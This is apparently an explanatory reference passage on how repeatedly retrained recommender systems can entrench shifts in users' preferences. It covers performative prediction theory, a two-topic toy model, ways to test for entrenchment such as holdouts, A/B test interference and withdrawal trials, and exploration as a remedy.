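# Keeping repeatedly retrained systems from entrenching the changes they cause in users

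## How repeated retraining can lock in a change in users

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or buy. Its operator fits a model to records of past behaviour, deploys it to users, gathers new records and fits the next model to those. The cycle has no planned end, since catalogues and tastes keep changing. But the new records come from people who have already been shown the old model's choices. If those choices altered what people like, believe or do out of habit, the next model learns the altered behaviour, and the records do not distinguish it from behaviour that was there before.

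A user shift is a change that a system causes in its users. Repeated retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to data gathered while the previous model was in use. An entrenched state is a user shift that continued retraining sustains, even though another reachable state would be better for users. Researchers and platforms have proposed five kinds of remedy: adding exploration or randomness to what the system shows, imposing diversity constraints, ranking items by approval from groups that usually disagree (bridging-based ranking), giving users controls, and training for long-term welfare instead of the next click. Judging any of these remedies first requires knowing what retraining does when nobody intervenes.

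The problem is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so makes the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in their survey *Performative Prediction* and use "performativity" for any influence a prediction has on what it predicts. Even when a forecast comes true because people reacted to it, the outcome may be one that nobody would have chosen.

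### The loop and its vocabulary

Suppose a video site uses a model to predict how long each visitor would watch each video, and puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the page. Visitors watch the top videos more, and some visitors come to like them more. The site records this viewing and trains a new model on it. The new model predicts longer viewing for the videos that were at the top, partly because they are good and partly because of where they were placed. The site then uses these predictions to rank the videos again.

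Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop its standard mathematical form. Write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that fix its predictions. Write D(θ) for the induced distribution: the data that users produce when model θ is deployed, including whatever θ changed in them. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, the penalty that model θ incurs on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the distribution that it induces itself:

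PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining takes account of only the first appearance. It holds the data fixed at whatever the last model produced and looks for the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it induces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all possible models, accounting for how users respond to each one. Neither property implies the other.

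Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining settles, using three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the induced distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the conditions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

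### When retraining settles on the worst model

It is tempting to read convergence as success. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, built a small example in which it is the opposite. The data consist of a single value that follows the model, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

so the learner (the party that fits the model) gains when θ and z are large with the same sign, and pays for large parameters. Set loss strength and smoothness to 1 and sensitivity to 0.75, and let θ run from −1 to 1. Given data at z, the best fit is θ = z. Since z is 0.75 times the deployed parameter, each retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75. A model that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.34, and on towards 0.

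Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives the performative risk, PR(θ) = −0.25θ². The risk is −0.25 at either end of the range, θ = −1 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0 at θ = 0, so retraining has led steadily to the worst available model.

One round of retraining shows how that can happen while every step looks like progress. The model at 0.8 induces data at 0.6 and has a loss of −0.16. On those same data, a parameter of 0.6 would have a slightly better loss of −0.18, so retraining picks 0.6. But once the new model is deployed, the data move to 0.45 and its actual loss is −0.09, which is worse than the old model's −0.16. In the next round, retraining again finds an improvement on the current data, and deployment again leaves the actual loss worse than before.

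Ordinary engineering practice would not catch this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes the usual stopping rule, which is to retrain until updates to the model fall below some threshold. In the example, the twelfth retraining is the first to move the parameter by less than 0.01, so an engineer using that threshold would stop there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the data at a stable point do not refute the model's optimality, because the model produced them. This is why Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers.

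The example is a deliberate worst case. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the data. This distance is short when feedback is weak. Here the bound is 1.5, but no point in the range is more than 1 from the stable one, so the bound excludes nothing. In this family of examples, the problem begins once ε exceeds γ/(2β), or 0.5 with these numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining reliably converges to the maximum of the performative risk.

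All of this concerns the learner's loss rather than users' welfare, and a model can do well on either one while doing badly on the other. A second example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this if its coin flips are read as clicks. Two groups of users would click on an item 60% and 40% of the time if left alone, and the model's prediction of a difference between them widens the actual difference by a fifth of the predicted amount. Retraining settles where prediction and behaviour agree, at 62.5% and 37.5%. The performatively optimal model exaggerates the difference. It predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, which pushes actual clicking to 63.3% and 36.7%. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because people whose choices are closer to certain are easier to predict. So the model that is best for the learner shifts users further than plain retraining does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner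 distinguish two ways to reach a low performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which moves the data to where they are easier to fit. Methods that seek the performative optimum can therefore serve as a remedy only if their loss stands for something users care about.

### The two-topic model

To talk about users it helps to have a model with a user in it. The two-topic model is this reference's own illustration, deliberately crude, and not an estimate of any real platform. One user divides her attention between two topics, A and B. Her lean x runs from −1 (only B) to 1 (only A), with 0 for an even split; a lean of 0.2 means that 60% of her interest goes to A. In each round the operator retrains the system on her latest behaviour, which reveals x exactly. The system then shows her a mix of items whose own lean is

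s = 2x/(1 + x²)

and she moves half way from where she was to what she saw, so that her new lean is (x + s)/2.

The formula for s gives each topic space in proportion to the square of the user's interest in it. Interests of 60% and 40% have squares of 0.36 and 0.16, so topic A gets about 69% of the space. The user's favourite topic gets a slightly larger share of the space than of her interest, as it would in any system that favours the items most likely to get a click.

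| Round | User's lean | Lean of what the system shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

After six rounds, a user who began with a mild preference gives 95% of her interest to topic A, and her preference is still moving toward 1. If she had started at −0.2, she would have moved to −1 by the same steps.

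There are three leans at which nothing changes: −1, 0 and 1. They behave differently under a disturbance. Near 0, the system shows roughly twice the user's lean, she moves half way there, and any small deviation grows by half in every round. Near 1, each round halves the remaining gap. The balanced state is thus a fixed point that a single stray click can undo, while the extremes pull users back. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. "Performatively stable" means only that retraining returns the same model, so all three states qualify. Whether users come back after a nudge is a separate matter.)

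The system's estimate of the user has zero error in every row of the table, both at 0.2, when she has barely begun to change, and at 0.9. If the operator tested last round's model on this round's behaviour, he would find an error of about 0.09 at first, rising to 0.15 midway through the change and falling to zero as the user approaches 1. By that measure the system looks healthiest once the change is entrenched, so neither high accuracy nor improving accuracy is a sign of health.

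Published models rest on similar assumptions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of update rule, which moves a user's opinion part of the way towards the recommended content. Its simulated users end in what it calls a biased stable equilibrium, with polarised opinions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports the same outcome for two groups that start out only slightly different. The 2025 work also simulates a loop in which the system only updates its measurements of users' interests, and the measurement error disappears over 50,000 time steps. Retraining is good at correcting mistakes about users, but it cannot correct a change in the users themselves, which it records accurately.

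Systems that ignore their own influence do not always go wrong. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a standard learning algorithm that treats tastes as fixed while the simulated users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learned what the population preferred, but the versions that exploited their current best guess most heavily could polarise users.

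In the basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The two-topic model has memory, so the same display affects a user at 0.2 differently from a user at 0.9. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) extended the theory to such cases because people adapt at different speeds and a population may keep shifting after the model stops changing. Memory matters for remedies because replacing the model is no longer enough to undo the changes it caused in users, as it would be in the basic framework.

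### Three ways a change can reinforce itself

People use "feedback loop" for several mechanisms that call for different responses. In the two-topic model, the extremes are attracting stable points, where the system comes to rest and to which it returns after small disturbances. Small differences can determine which extreme a user reaches. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one user and one recommender. In that model, a user who starts with a strong enough opinion can only go one way, but a user with a mild opinion can end up seeing mostly content from either side under the same system.

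If a model's predictions influence users strongly enough, repeated retraining can cause drift that never settles. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates this with watch time. Suppose the average time that visitors spend on a video equals a part that reflects its quality, say 1 minute, plus β times the model's own prediction, where β is the strength of feedback, not the smoothness of a loss. With β at 0.5, predictions that start from 0 go to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settle at 2. With β at 1, they go to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. With β at 1.2, each step is larger than the last. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) finds that a user's interest in an item can also grow or shrink without limit, and that this happens fastest when the system's predictions are perfect. Real watch time has a ceiling, and drift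 that reaches it will look like a stable point.

Hardt's main result, by contrast, is the best theoretical reason for optimism about retraining. A strong enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge. The penalty divides each fitted value by 1 + δ, so with β at 1.2 and δ at 1, the runaway sequence settles at 1.25. If feedback is also equally strong for all items, the predictions end up in proportion to quality, so the better video ranks higher even when quality accounts for only a small part of what visitors do.

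If feedback is stronger for some items than for others, the ranking can be wrong. Under Hardt's formula without a penalty, an item with a quality part of 1 and feedback of 0.8 settles at 5, above an item with a quality part of 2 and feedback of 0.2, which settles at 2.5. A penalty of δ = 1 brings them to 0.83 and 1.11 and restores the order. More fundamentally, the approach requires that the model not affect quality itself. If the system changes the taste by which users judge quality, there may be no fixed part for retraining to find. The two-topic model is pessimistic because it has no fixed part, whereas real users presumably have some interests that no feed will change. How large that fixed part is in real people is an important empirical question.

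A loop can also lack a stable point without running away. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a learner can avoid this by randomising over a series of models, provided that the series does nearly as well on its accumulated data as the best single model would have done in hindsight. Gradient descent meets this condition for the usual convex losses, and retraining on all the data gathered so far meets it for some of them. The resulting mixture is performatively stable however people respond, and the result extends to users with memory. This explains why ordinary training methods seldom run away, but it doesn't rule out entrenchment, because an entrenched state is also stable.

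A state can be hard to leave without being strictly permanent. In *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020) simulated people who each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one person copies either another person or, with a set probability, a personal information source that tends to repeat the opinion she has held most often. Each update multiplies, by a constant c, the odds that the source will repeat her current opinion. The odds therefore depend on how many more updates have left her with one opinion than with the other. If c is 1.1 and 30 updates have left her with one opinion and 20 with the other, a lead of ten, the source repeats the leading opinion 72% of the time. With a lead of fifty, the figure is 99%. As the lead grows, the source becomes less likely to offer the other opinion, but the probability never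 reaches zero.

The simulated population always reached consensus eventually without the personal source, but every run stayed stuck in disagreement when the source was strong. *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (2021) likewise found that its simulated system could stay trapped in one region for a long time before moving on. For an operator, this may differ little in practice from an attracting stable point, except that the operator could conceivably wait for the system to leave by chance, and could mistake a long stay for a permanent one after a short trial.

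### What an intervention can achieve

An intervention can succeed in four ways, and claims about remedies often conflate them. Prevention means the system never enters the entrenched state while the intervention is in force. Slowing means the system still moves toward that state but takes longer to reach it. Weakening means an entrenched state remains but is less extreme. Escape means the system leaves an entrenched state and further retraining does not return it to that state.

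Slowing the change is the easiest result to mistake for something better. Suppose the user in the two-topic model moves only a tenth of the way to what she sees in each round, instead of half. She now takes 31 rounds to get from 0.2 to 0.9, instead of six. After five rounds she would be at 0.31 instead of 0.83, and researchers who ended their experiment there might conclude that the problem was nearly solved, even though she is still moving toward 1.

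Suppose that near balance the system shows a user content with k times her lean, and she moves a fraction w of the way towards it. Each round then multiplies her lean by 1 + w(k − 1). If k is above 1, her lean grows, however small w is. If k is exactly 1, the system mirrors her and her lean stays the same. If k is below 1, she drifts back towards balance. Making users less impressionable therefore only slows the growth, and preventing it requires lowering k to 1 or less. Lowering k near balance protects only users who start near it, unless the system also stops amplifying larger leans. An intervention that still amplified small leans but moved the point where users settle from 1 to, say, 0.6 would count as weakening the effect.

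Escape is harder because of memory. If a one-off campaign moves a user from 0.95 to 0.05 and the system then returns to its old rule, she is above 0.9 again within ten rounds. To hold her near balance, the operator has to keep the intervention in force or change the rule permanently, and anyone who claims escape should say which the operator did.

A field experiment suggests that removing the cause of a change in users may not reverse the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction,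 but switching users the other way had no comparable effect.

The algorithm led users to follow conservative political activists, and users kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. According to the researchers, this carried the algorithm's influence over into the chronological feed. The experiment did not test retraining, it found no significant change in partisanship or in hostility between parties, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand may differ from the rest. But it shows an effect that persisted for seven weeks after its cause was removed, and the same kind of persistence makes escape difficult in the two-topic model.

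The definition of an entrenched state also requires that another reachable state be better for users, which measurement alone can't establish. The equations of the two-topic model give no reason to consider 0 better than 1. A person who tries a little jazz, hears more of it and ends up listening to nothing else has followed the path in the table, and she may be happy with the result. The model includes the assumption that users are better off near balance so that an intervention has a goal. In a real system, someone has to justify the claim that another state would be better for users.

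The user is the obvious judge of her feed, but her judgement can change over repeated rounds of retraining. At the start, with a lean of 0.2, she might consider a feed devoted almost wholly to topic A a distortion. Six rounds later she would find the same feed about right. Engagement tends to match her later judgement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* assumes, plausibly, that people engage more with recommendations that match their current opinion, and its most polarised populations are also its most engaged.

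*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways of defining the objective of a system that serves people whose preferences change, partly under the system's own influence. It concluded that there may be no definitive notion of what is optimal. It also found that common ways of training recommenders come closest to objectives that reward a system for influencing preferences or locking them in. An operator who leaves the standard unstated therefore cannot count on the system being neutral. Calling a state entrenched combines a factual claim, that retraining sustains it and users could reach a different state, with a judgement that the different state would be better. People who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about that judgement.

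## Checking whether a system is entrenched and whether an intervention has worked

An operator can easily check whether a model is performatively stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new model does better on them. But, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, those data generally contain no information about how any other model would perform once deployed, so the operator can't use them to find out whether a better state exists. In the two-topic model, the balanced state and both extremes pass the check.

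To learn more, the operator needs data that the stable model would not have produced. To get it, the operator has to treat some users differently and usually follow them through many rounds of retraining.

### Keeping some users off the system

The most direct test is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users whom the operator keeps off the retrained system for months or years. The difference between this group and everyone else is an estimate of how much the system has changed its users.

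The estimate depends on what the holdout group sees. In the two-topic model, a holdout user whose feed mirrors her own lean stays at 0.2, while the retrained system moves its users to 1, a gap of 0.8. If the holdout group instead gets a frozen copy of the first model, it keeps seeing the mix that model chose at the start, which has a lean of 0.38. The holdout user then drifts to 0.38 and stops there, so the gap is only 0.62. Comparing against the frozen copy isolates the effect of retraining, but it understates the effect of the whole system because the frozen copy also shifts users.

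A holdout should also include new users from the day they join, before the system can influence them. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a summary of the X experiment, notes that earlier large trials found little change in political attitudes after an algorithmic feed was switched off, but could not determine whether past exposure had already shaped those attitudes.

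Even a well-run holdout shows only that a shift has occurred, not that retraining would bring it back after a disturbance, which is part of what "entrenched" means.

A simulation study illustrates why operators need both a holdout and a record over time. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two years of further choices. For each choice, a simulated user either picked from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose independently from a mix of generally popular items, their own past favourites and items new to them. The probability of picking from the list, called the adoption rate, was fixed at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. The researchers tested eight recommender algorithms and retrained each one every simulated month,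 for 24 rounds. During the first year they retrained on all the data gathered so far, and after that on the latest twelve months plus the original training data.

They measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a user has consumed all her items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her consumption goes to a few of them. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had more diverse consumption under all eight algorithms. On Amazon the differences were small, and for some algorithms diversity was slightly lower at intermediate adoption rates. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, had concluded from Amazon data that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

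However, individual diversity fell throughout the two years at every fixed adoption rate, on both datasets. Users with a higher adoption rate started with higher diversity, which then declined along a similar path. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory and that the loop progressively narrows what people consume.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because diversity also fell among the simulated users with an adoption rate of 0, who never took a recommendation. Their own rule for choosing, which favours popular items and past favourites, may be enough to cause the decline. The measure may also contribute, because a longer history can look less diverse even though the user's tastes have stayed the same. After two purchases, a user's Gini coefficient is 0 whether she bought one item twice or two items once. After ten purchases split eight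 and two, it is 0.3. An operator who tracked only the people using the recommender would have blamed it for a decline that also occurred in the zero-adoption group.

The comparison with zero adoption does show other effects. On Amazon, with an algorithm called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items, which measures how concentrated total demand is, rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Under three of the algorithms, the overlap between users' purchase histories more than doubled. But these are changes in consumption. The simulation computes what users like from item popularity and their past consumption, so it can't separate a change in taste from a change in what the system offered.

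### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. The usual analysis assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other users get. Retraining violates this assumption if a single model learns from both groups.

A variant of the two-topic model shows how large the error can be. Suppose one model serves everybody and responds only to the average lean of all users, which starts at 0.01. Ordinary users see content with about twice the average lean, treated users see content that matches the average, and everyone moves halfway toward what they see. If the operator treated everyone, the average would stay at 0.01. If he treated nobody, it would reach about 0.076 after five rounds. If he treats a random half, the treated users are at 0.020 after five rounds and the others at 0.041. Because the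 shared model learns from both groups, the treated users still drift and the untreated users drift more slowly than they would if nobody were treated. The measured difference between the groups is less than a third of the true effect, and an intervention that would prevent the shift if applied to everyone appears only to slow it.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this on a large commercial recommender. The operator boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the untreated countries, those whose viewing had overlapped most with that of the treated countries also engaged more with recent content. This is a correlation across countries, but it fits the explanation that the shared model learned from treated users which new items were good.

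Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm perform better in an A/B test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a "greedy" algorithm, which always shows whatever has the best record so far. On its own, it can stay with an inferior item indefinitely because it never gathers data on the alternatives, and its losses grow in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it learns from those experiments without running any itself, and its expected total losses stay below a fixed limit. The experimenting algorithm then looks worse in the test, although it would do far better if each ran alone. The analysis assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but it implies that an operator who tests added exploration as a remedy for entrenchment may reject it if the groups share data, because the control group benefits from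 the exploration too.

Li and colleagues propose a check that fits the way companies already launch changes. The operator moves users in stages to the algorithm that appeared to win the test. If average performance across all users falls as more users are moved, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

Training a separate model on each group's data removes this source of error but leaves each model with less data. The groups may still share content. If a treatment promotes unknown creators, those creators may post more, and control users will see the extra posts. Treated and untreated items also compete for the same viewers. The strictest design therefore divides the content as well as the users, so that each group has its own model and catalogue.

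That design can itself reduce viewing time, because each group sees only part of the catalogue. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by giving every group the same ranking policy and varying only how much of the catalogue each could see. In a group with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for exploration content (new material from creators whom the viewer doesn't follow) by 12.3%. In a group with only 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was at most about a tenth as large, but many of these experiments set out to study exploration content.

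The problem may persist on a bigger platform. If the best matches between viewers and items are far better than typical ones (a heavy-tailed distribution), Shen and colleagues show that keeping only a fraction p of a large catalogue reduces the best match's value by about 1 − p^(1/α), where a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 10 and a tenth of the catalogue is kept, the loss is about 21%, whatever the catalogue's original size. An operator who compares an isolated group with the ordinary site would count this loss as an effect of the intervention, so the comparison has to be with an equally small isolated group that doesn't get the intervention.

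### Retraining separate copies from the same start

Separate models also allow a test for path dependence, meaning that small early accidents determine where a system ends up. The operator starts several identical copies of the system, randomly assigns users to them, and lets each copy retrain on its own users. If the copies end up far apart under identical rules, more than one outcome was possible, and chance determined which one each copy reached.

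Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence. In the two-topic model, every copy takes a user who starts at 0.2 to the same extreme, so the copies agree perfectly even though the state is entrenched. Averages can also hide divergence. If many users start at 0 and stray clicks send half of them to each extreme, every copy ends with the same average and the same spread, even though each user's final position was a matter of chance. Comparing copies therefore reveals path dependence mainly in things that a copy's users share, such as which posts become popular.

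An operator could detect path dependence in individual users by giving two random groups slightly different feeds at the start, putting both on the same retrained system, and checking whether the gap between the groups grows. In the two-topic model, users who start 0.1 apart, at 0.05 and −0.05, are 0.71 apart after five rounds. The gap would shrink for users near an extreme.

A field experiment with separate copies is under way, or may already have finished. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial on the Trending News feed run by Graze, which makes tools for building feeds on the social network Bluesky. The plan permanently assigns each user to one of nine separate "worlds", three for each of three ranking rules. The team expects about 9,000 users.

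One rule resembles the feed's existing ranking, which rewards posts for likes, replies and reposts. The other two divide a post's interactions by the number of times the feed has shown it, so that a post doesn't rise merely because more people have seen it. They differ in how heavily they smooth the result. Smoothing keeps a few early reactions from having too much effect on a post's ranking. Suppose 2% of views lead to a like on average, and a new post has one like from two views, a raw rate of 50%. Adding ten imaginary views at the average rate lowers it to 10%.

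To measure divergence, the researchers group posts by the hour they entered the feed and calculate each post's share of its group's total exposure, counting only the top six positions. For each post, they then calculate the Gini mean difference, which is the average absolute gap in share between pairs of the three worlds that use the same rule. A post with shares of 1%, 2% and 3% has gaps of 1, 1 and 2 points, so its score is 1.33 points. The rule's unpredictability is the average score across posts.

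Worlds could also agree because they all follow what is popular across Bluesky. The researchers therefore compare each world with a ranking that no user sees, based only on Bluesky-wide interactions. They also compare rules among posts whose exposure has moved equally far from that ranking.

The team revised the registration on 22 June 2026. The revision moved the intervention from 27 April to 30 June to a new period of 23 June to 23 September, and the end of the trial from 31 October 2026 to 23 March 2027. In the May version, Gaffney and colleagues expected both exposure-adjusted rules to make outcomes more predictable. The central hypothesis of the June version is the opposite, that rules that spread attention more evenly may do so by making outcomes less predictable.

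No results had appeared by early December 2026. The June registration predates the intervention, so it doesn't show whether the trial kept to its schedule. Graze's *Better, Together* (26 August 2026) announced that the company was joining Flipboard. This change of ownership or management came in the middle of the planned period and could matter if it altered the feed.

The trial's results will be more informative about rankings than about people. Posts leave the feed within 48 hours, so each hour's posts compete in a new, short contest, and the main outcomes are exposure and engagement. Divergence between worlds would show that early luck matters under a given rule, but not that any user's tastes had changed.

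Operators who can't run separate copies can check for the same kind of luck by repeating the analysis in *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) on their existing logs, without changing anyone's feed. The paper examined 64,853 groups of posts with identical text across 250 Bluesky feeds. In 33% of the groups, a feed returned one copy and left out another. With feed, time and text held constant, authors whom the feed had never returned before scored 0.061 lower on reciprocal rank, a scale on which first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and third as 0.33. None of the 304 features of media and post type that the researchers checked explained the gap. This evidence is observational, and authors with a record on a feed may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't observe.

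### Withdrawing the intervention

To find out whether users will stay in the better state an intervention has moved them to, the operator has to remove the intervention, resume ordinary retraining and see whether the original shift returns. If it does, the intervention was only suppressing it. Removing the intervention for a random half of the treated users and comparing them with the rest works best, because tastes and content also change over time for other reasons.

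The main danger is to stop measuring too soon. If the user in the two-topic model is at 0.05 when the intervention ends, and moves only a tenth of the way toward what she sees each round, she is at 0.13 after ten rounds and seems to have stayed near balance. But her lean is still growing by about a tenth of its size each round, so its trend is more informative than its level.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a trial of this form on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform slightly raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one such video had appeared. The intervention backfired, with late-night use 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the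 control group and total use 2.18% higher.

The researchers followed both groups for eight weeks after the boost ended. The effect on late-night use shrank from 13.8% in the campaign week to 3.6% in the last week. The effect on total use stayed between 0.8% and 1% for six weeks, then became statistically indistinguishable from zero. A one-month follow-up would have made the change in total use look permanent.

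Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to the recommender, which learned from users' reactions to the celebrity videos and changed what it showed them afterwards. To support this, they split how much of a category users play into two factors: how much of it the system recommends, and how often users play what it recommends. The amount recommended changed and stayed changed. For instance, videos about games took up 3.9% more of treated users' feeds than of control users' feeds over the eight weeks, in relative terms. But users also played recommended videos more often in almost every category, which could result from better matching or from a change in the users themselves. The effects of a brief intervention can persist in the model, the users or both, and an operator who wants to undo a shift needs to know which.

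### Measuring users outside the feed

All the behaviour a feed records depends partly on what the feed offered. Suppose a user with a lean of 0.2, who gives 60% of her interest to topic A, sees a feed that is 97% A. If her clicks follow her interest multiplied by the space each topic gets, 98% of them will go to A. She looks almost fully converted in the log, although her interests haven't changed. Dividing each topic's clicks by its share of the feed recovers the 60% in this simple case. The correction is less reliable in a real feed, because items differ in quality and position and the model has selected the ones she is most likely to click.

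Surveys and choices made away from the ranked feed avoid part of this problem. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a test in which alternative ranking algorithms slightly improved people's regard for the political outgroup and their trust in others. Survey questions placed inside the feed showed no effect, so researchers relying on them alone would have reported a failure.

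However, the effect on attitudes was about 0.03 standard deviations, so a simple comparison would need roughly 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the same people beforehand can reduce that number. If an operator surveys a few hundred users and finds no effect, that is very weak evidence that an effect this small is absent.

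Surveys also can't settle which state is better for users, because the standard users judge by may have shifted too. An operator can at least detect such a shift by asking the same questions before and after exposure and comparing the answers with those of a holdout group. What people say they want may still differ from what they would choose, so the operator has reason to collect data on both.

### A checklist for the evidence

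Most studies of remedies run only some of these tests. Four questions help to sort out what a given result can support:

- **Was the model retrained on the treated users?** If the model stayed fixed, the study measured users' response to a changed feed and left out the loop. If one model learned from treated and untreated users together, the measured effect may be too small or have the wrong sign.
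- **For how many rounds?** A few rounds can't distinguish prevention from slowing. The number of rounds matters more than the number of weeks, and the trend at the end matters as much as the final level.
- **Did the researchers measure users' preferences, or only exposure?** A more varied feed is a change in what the system shows. Clicks and viewing time mix exposure with preference.
- **Did anyone withdraw the intervention?** Without withdrawal followed by further retraining, a study can support prevention, slowing or weakening, but not escape without continued intervention.

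## Adding exploration and randomisation

A recommender explores when it shows a user something other than the items its current model ranks highest for her. Engineers do this mainly to learn, since a model trained only on its own choices has no record of how people respond to anything else. Exploration could reduce entrenchment by correcting a model that is wrong about users or content, or by changing the users themselves through showing them things the model would have left out. Most methods aim at the first effect. Only the second would help in the two-topic model, where the operator already knows exactly what the user likes but the system keeps changing it.

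### Four procedures and their costs

The simplest procedure fills a fixed share of the feed with items drawn at random. The operator chooses the share and the pool. Users get weaker recommendations in those places for as long as the policy runs, because the items there aren't chosen to suit them. In return, the operator knows the exact probability with which each random item appeared, which helps in correcting the data later.

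Uncertainty-based methods concentrate exploration where the system knows least. An upper confidence bound algorithm scores each item by its click rate so far plus a bonus for having had few showings. In the version that Jiang and colleagues simulated, an item with T showings after t rounds has the score

click rate + √(2 ln(1 + t(ln t)²) / T)

Suppose a system shows one item per round and has run for 1,010 rounds. An item with 500 clicks from 1,000 showings has a click rate of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.15. A newer item with 3 clicks from 10 showings has a click rate of 0.30 and a bonus of 1.47. The system adds each item's click rate to its bonus and picks the higher total, with no randomness, so it shows the newer item next. If people keep clicking that item 30% of the time, its bonus shrinks until the first item has the higher total again, after about 180 showings.

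Thompson sampling achieves something similar through random draws. For each item, the system draws one click rate at random from the range that the data leave plausible, then shows the item with the highest draw. With the same two records and no other knowledge, it would show the new item about 11% of the time. Both methods explore less as records accumulate, which limits the clicks lost to exploration, but any effect on users also fades.

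Reserved slots are places in the feed that only new or little-seen content can fill. The operator sets how many slots there are, how old an item can be, and how many positive reactions it can get before it has to compete in the ordinary ranking. The system usually still fills these slots with items it predicts the user will like, so little of the selection is random. Engagement falls somewhat in the short run because predictions for new items are poor.

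An operator can also randomise over models instead of items, by keeping the models from successive rounds of training and picking one at random for each prediction. The operator must then store and serve many models, and deploy each one at least once to see how people respond to it. A user may also get inconsistent results from one visit to the next.

In the two-topic model, uncertainty-based exploration has no effect because the algorithm has no uncertainty about the user. Reserving slots for new items also has no effect if those items have the same topic mix as the rest of the feed. Showing random items is a cruder method, but it does change where the user ends up.

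### How much randomness it takes

Suppose the operator gives a share e of the feed to items split evenly between the two topics and ranks the rest as before. The even share has a lean of 0, so the feed as a whole has a lean of

s = (1 − e) · 2x/(1 + x²)

The user stops moving when s equals x. Apart from x = 0, that happens where 1 + x² = 2(1 − e), which gives a lasting lean of √(1 − 2e) in either direction. For a user who starts at 0.2, the results are:

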